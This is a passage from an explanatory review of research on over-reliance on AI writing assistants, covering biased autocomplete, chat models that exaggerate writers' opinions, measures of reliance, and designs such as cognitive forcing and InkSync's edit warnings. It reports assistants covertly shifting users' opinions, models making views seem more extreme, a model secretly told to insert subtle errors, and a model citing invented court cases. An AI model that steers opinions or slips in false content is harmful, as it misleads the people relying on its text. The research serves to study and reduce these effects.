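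To find out how suggestions get into a text, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) replayed writing sessions to 19 people and asked what they had been thinking when each suggestion appeared. Participants had stopped working out what they thought about the topic and started judging whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen. They felt in control because they could always delete a suggestion. One participant wasn't bothered that their text had moved away from a neutral position, because they believed they could undo anything they disagreed with. Another read the first few suggestions in full, then began accepting them without reading to the end.

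Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When the assistant had suggested a topic, the odds that it appeared in the post were about four times as high, and the odds that people wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. This may be partly because people's writing shaped the suggestions, since a model continuing a sentence about loneliness will suggest more about loneliness. But the assistants were assigned at random, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying, while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

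The assistant's suggestions supplied about 31% of the text, but people who had them finished only about 7.5% sooner than those who didn't, partly because reading the suggestions took time.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two newer experiments, with 2,582 participants, in *Science Advances*. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), biased suggestions in the first experiment moved opinions on standardised testing by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. A list of the same arguments, shown before people started writing, had less effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

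In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Scientific American, someone asked whether the death penalty should be legal might see a suggestion arguing that it should not. Participants' opinions shifted towards the assistant's position, while those of the control group did not. Most people again found the assistant balanced. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade.

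### Ordinary assistants also change the message

The assistants in these experiments were deliberately biased, but Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested three ordinary chat models from 2025. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals as a rating from 0 to 100, as bullet points and as a full paragraph. A model then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph, and the participants edited it until they felt it reflected their opinion.

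Writers changed the model's paragraph in only 23% of cases, and usually very little. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. But readers who did not know about the AI thought the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs were more extreme (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confident (by 7.8 points). Most writers had said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme.

The effect was smaller when the model had more of the writer's own text. The table gives the average change across 20 qualities, such as clarity, confidence and friendliness, that readers rated on 100-point scales.

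| What the model received | Average change in readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 10.5 points |
| Bullet points | 10.2 points |
| Full paragraph, to "improve" | 6.0 points |
| Full paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.8 points |

Bullet points are guidance much like keywords, but they barely reduced the change compared with a number alone. A difference from the writer's own paragraph is not always an error, though, because that paragraph may have expressed the writer's opinion badly. In about half the cases where writers preferred the model's version, they said it reflected their opinion better.

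The changes also affected how readers treated the writers. In a follow-up game with real money, 802 readers could entrust up to 20 pence to the author of a paragraph. They gave AI-assisted writers 2.5 pence more than unaided ones when the AI had changed the impression a lot, and 0.6 pence more when the change was small.

### Why over-reliance on text is hard to measure

Suggestions can change the mind of someone who accepts none of them, yet a count of accepted suggestions would record no reliance at all. Older studies had an easier task because they dealt with single answers. Some counted how often people switched from their own first answer to the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

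weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer).

If someone guesses that a clinic sees 100 patients a week, the AI says 200, and the person settles on 150, the weight is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5.

These measures need a first answer and a single piece of advice, and calling the result over-reliance also requires knowing the right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues explain why conversations with a language model often lack all three. People refine a text over many turns, so there is no single moment when they accept or reject it. They may adopt the structure of an argument while rejecting its facts. Questions about careers or relationships often have no agreed right answer.

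Ibrahim and colleagues propose several other ways to measure over-reliance, all with gaps. Edit distance measures how much of the model's draft the user changed, but as with the nurses' handover notes, it does not show whether the edits corrected any errors. Researchers can also check later whether users achieved what they wanted, although a bad outcome can have causes other than the AI's text. Tracking whether people open sources shows how much they check, but not whether they understood what they read. Planted errors give the clearest count of what users miss, but they are usually far more frequent than errors in ordinary use.

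Most direct evidence of harm from over-reliance on language models still comes from isolated cases. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of good measures. They expect errors to become harder to spot as models improve, because the surrounding text will be more convincing.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to make people think before the AI's answer can influence them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such methods, which they call cognitive forcing. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested and explained a replacement, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

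In one version, people made their own choice first and could then revise it. In another, they had to click to see the AI's suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion at once or had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two designs. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
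|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it in 64% of cases if they saw its suggestion at once and in 48% with the forcing designs. People without AI still did much better on these questions.

Overall accuracy barely changed, so the forcing designs must have led people to get some other questions wrong. Judging by the averages in the table, when the AI was right, people seem to have answered correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. At those rates, the gains and losses cancel out if the AI is wrong about a fifth of the time. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by about four percentage points. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, but it suggests that forcing designs suit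 unreliable systems better than reliable ones.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a delay. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, versus 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance.

For a writing task, deciding first means writing a draft, which uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. It may not make people much more critical either. All the writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues wrote their own paragraph before they saw the model's, and they still left the model's text unchanged in 77% of cases. No group saw the model's paragraph first, so people might have edited even less if they had not written their own first.

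### Showing how confident the AI is

Another design in the meal experiment showed people a message with the AI's confidence level whenever the AI was uncertain. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the design that showed only the suggestion and its explanation.

The rating in that message applied to a whole suggestion. In a longer text, a program could highlight the doubtful words, but this works only if the model assigns low confidence to its errors. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models cannot yet estimate their own uncertainty reliably. A reader may then trust a false statement more because the program did not highlight it.

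### General warnings and less biased text

Two large studies found that warning people about bias did not help. In the second *Science Advances* experiment, the researchers told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. According to Dolan, neither message reduced the shift in opinions.

Röttger and colleagues tested warnings on 669 new writers. The warnings explained, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, and writers had to acknowledge them before editing and again before choosing a version. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the model's paragraph or preferred it to their own.

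The researchers then changed the text before writers saw it. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration (6.2 points, compared with 7.4 without the instruction). The exaggeration fell significantly, to 3.4 points, when the model wrote several paragraphs and the program picked the one it predicted readers would find closest to the writer's own position.

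Writers were less satisfied with this method, preferring the model's paragraph to their own in 49% of cases, compared with 59% without it. The chosen paragraphs also did less to make writers seem clear and confident, an effect people had liked. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to make such changes unless someone finds a way around this trade-off.

### Warning about a particular edit

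A warning may work better if it points to a specific phrase and offers a way to check it. Laban, Vig and colleagues built such warnings into InkSync, a text editor that uses GPT-4 (*Beyond the Chat*, 2023). When a user asks for a change, the model returns each edit as a separate record with the old text, the new text and a label showing whether the edit adds new information. The user sees the edits inside the document and can accept or dismiss each one.

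If an edit adds information, InkSync displays a warning and offers to help verify the new information. For example, if the model changes "visit the island" to "visit the island's three volcanoes", the program suggests web searches that could confirm the number. The warning means only that the fact was not in the draft, not that the edit is wrong. It also depends on the model labelling its own edit correctly.

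To test this, the researchers secretly instructed the model to add subtle errors to about half its replies. Thirty-five people then customised travel emails about Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, once without the warnings and checks and once with them.

| Average per session | Without warnings and checks | With warnings and checks |
|---|---|---|
| False edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| False edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
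| Share of false edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

The share of false edits kept out of the emails almost doubled, but more than half still got in. People did the session without warnings first, so practice or growing suspicion may explain part of the gain. Because the researchers tested warnings and checks together, it is unclear whether a warning alone would have helped. They also do not report how many accurate edits people rejected, so the gain in overall accuracy is unknown.

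In a final survey, participants rated the system's accuracy only 3.2 out of 5, so many of them had noticed that it made mistakes, but doubt alone may not lead people to check. In an earlier survey of 64 professionals, from which Laban and colleagues recruited many of the participants, about 60% said they verify new information from a language model with an outside tool such as a search engine. But without InkSync's help, participants accepted roughly three quarters of the false edits, although the six-minute limit gave them little time to look anything up.

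The suggested searches are also the closest test here of showing people sources. Participants opened at least one search in 94% of their checks, and 85% said they could verify most or all edits this way. A list of sources written by the model would be less reliable, because the model can invent the sources too. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief citing six cases that did not exist, which they would have discovered by trying to open the sources.

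Each check took 44 seconds on average, and people made about two per session, which would use about a quarter of the six minutes they had for an email. They did not seem to resent this, rating the warnings 4.0 out of 5 for usefulness and the checking process 4.3 for being straightforward.

InkSync also has an audit mode, in which a second person checks everything in the finished text that came from the model. When people had checked facts while editing an email and someone else then audited it, the two steps together caught 73% of the false edits, compared with 23% when neither was available. Checking while editing had already kept out 43.5%, so the audit caught only about half of the rest. At 44 seconds per check, auditing a report with 20 added facts would take about 15 minutes and, at the same catch rate, would miss about half of the false ones.
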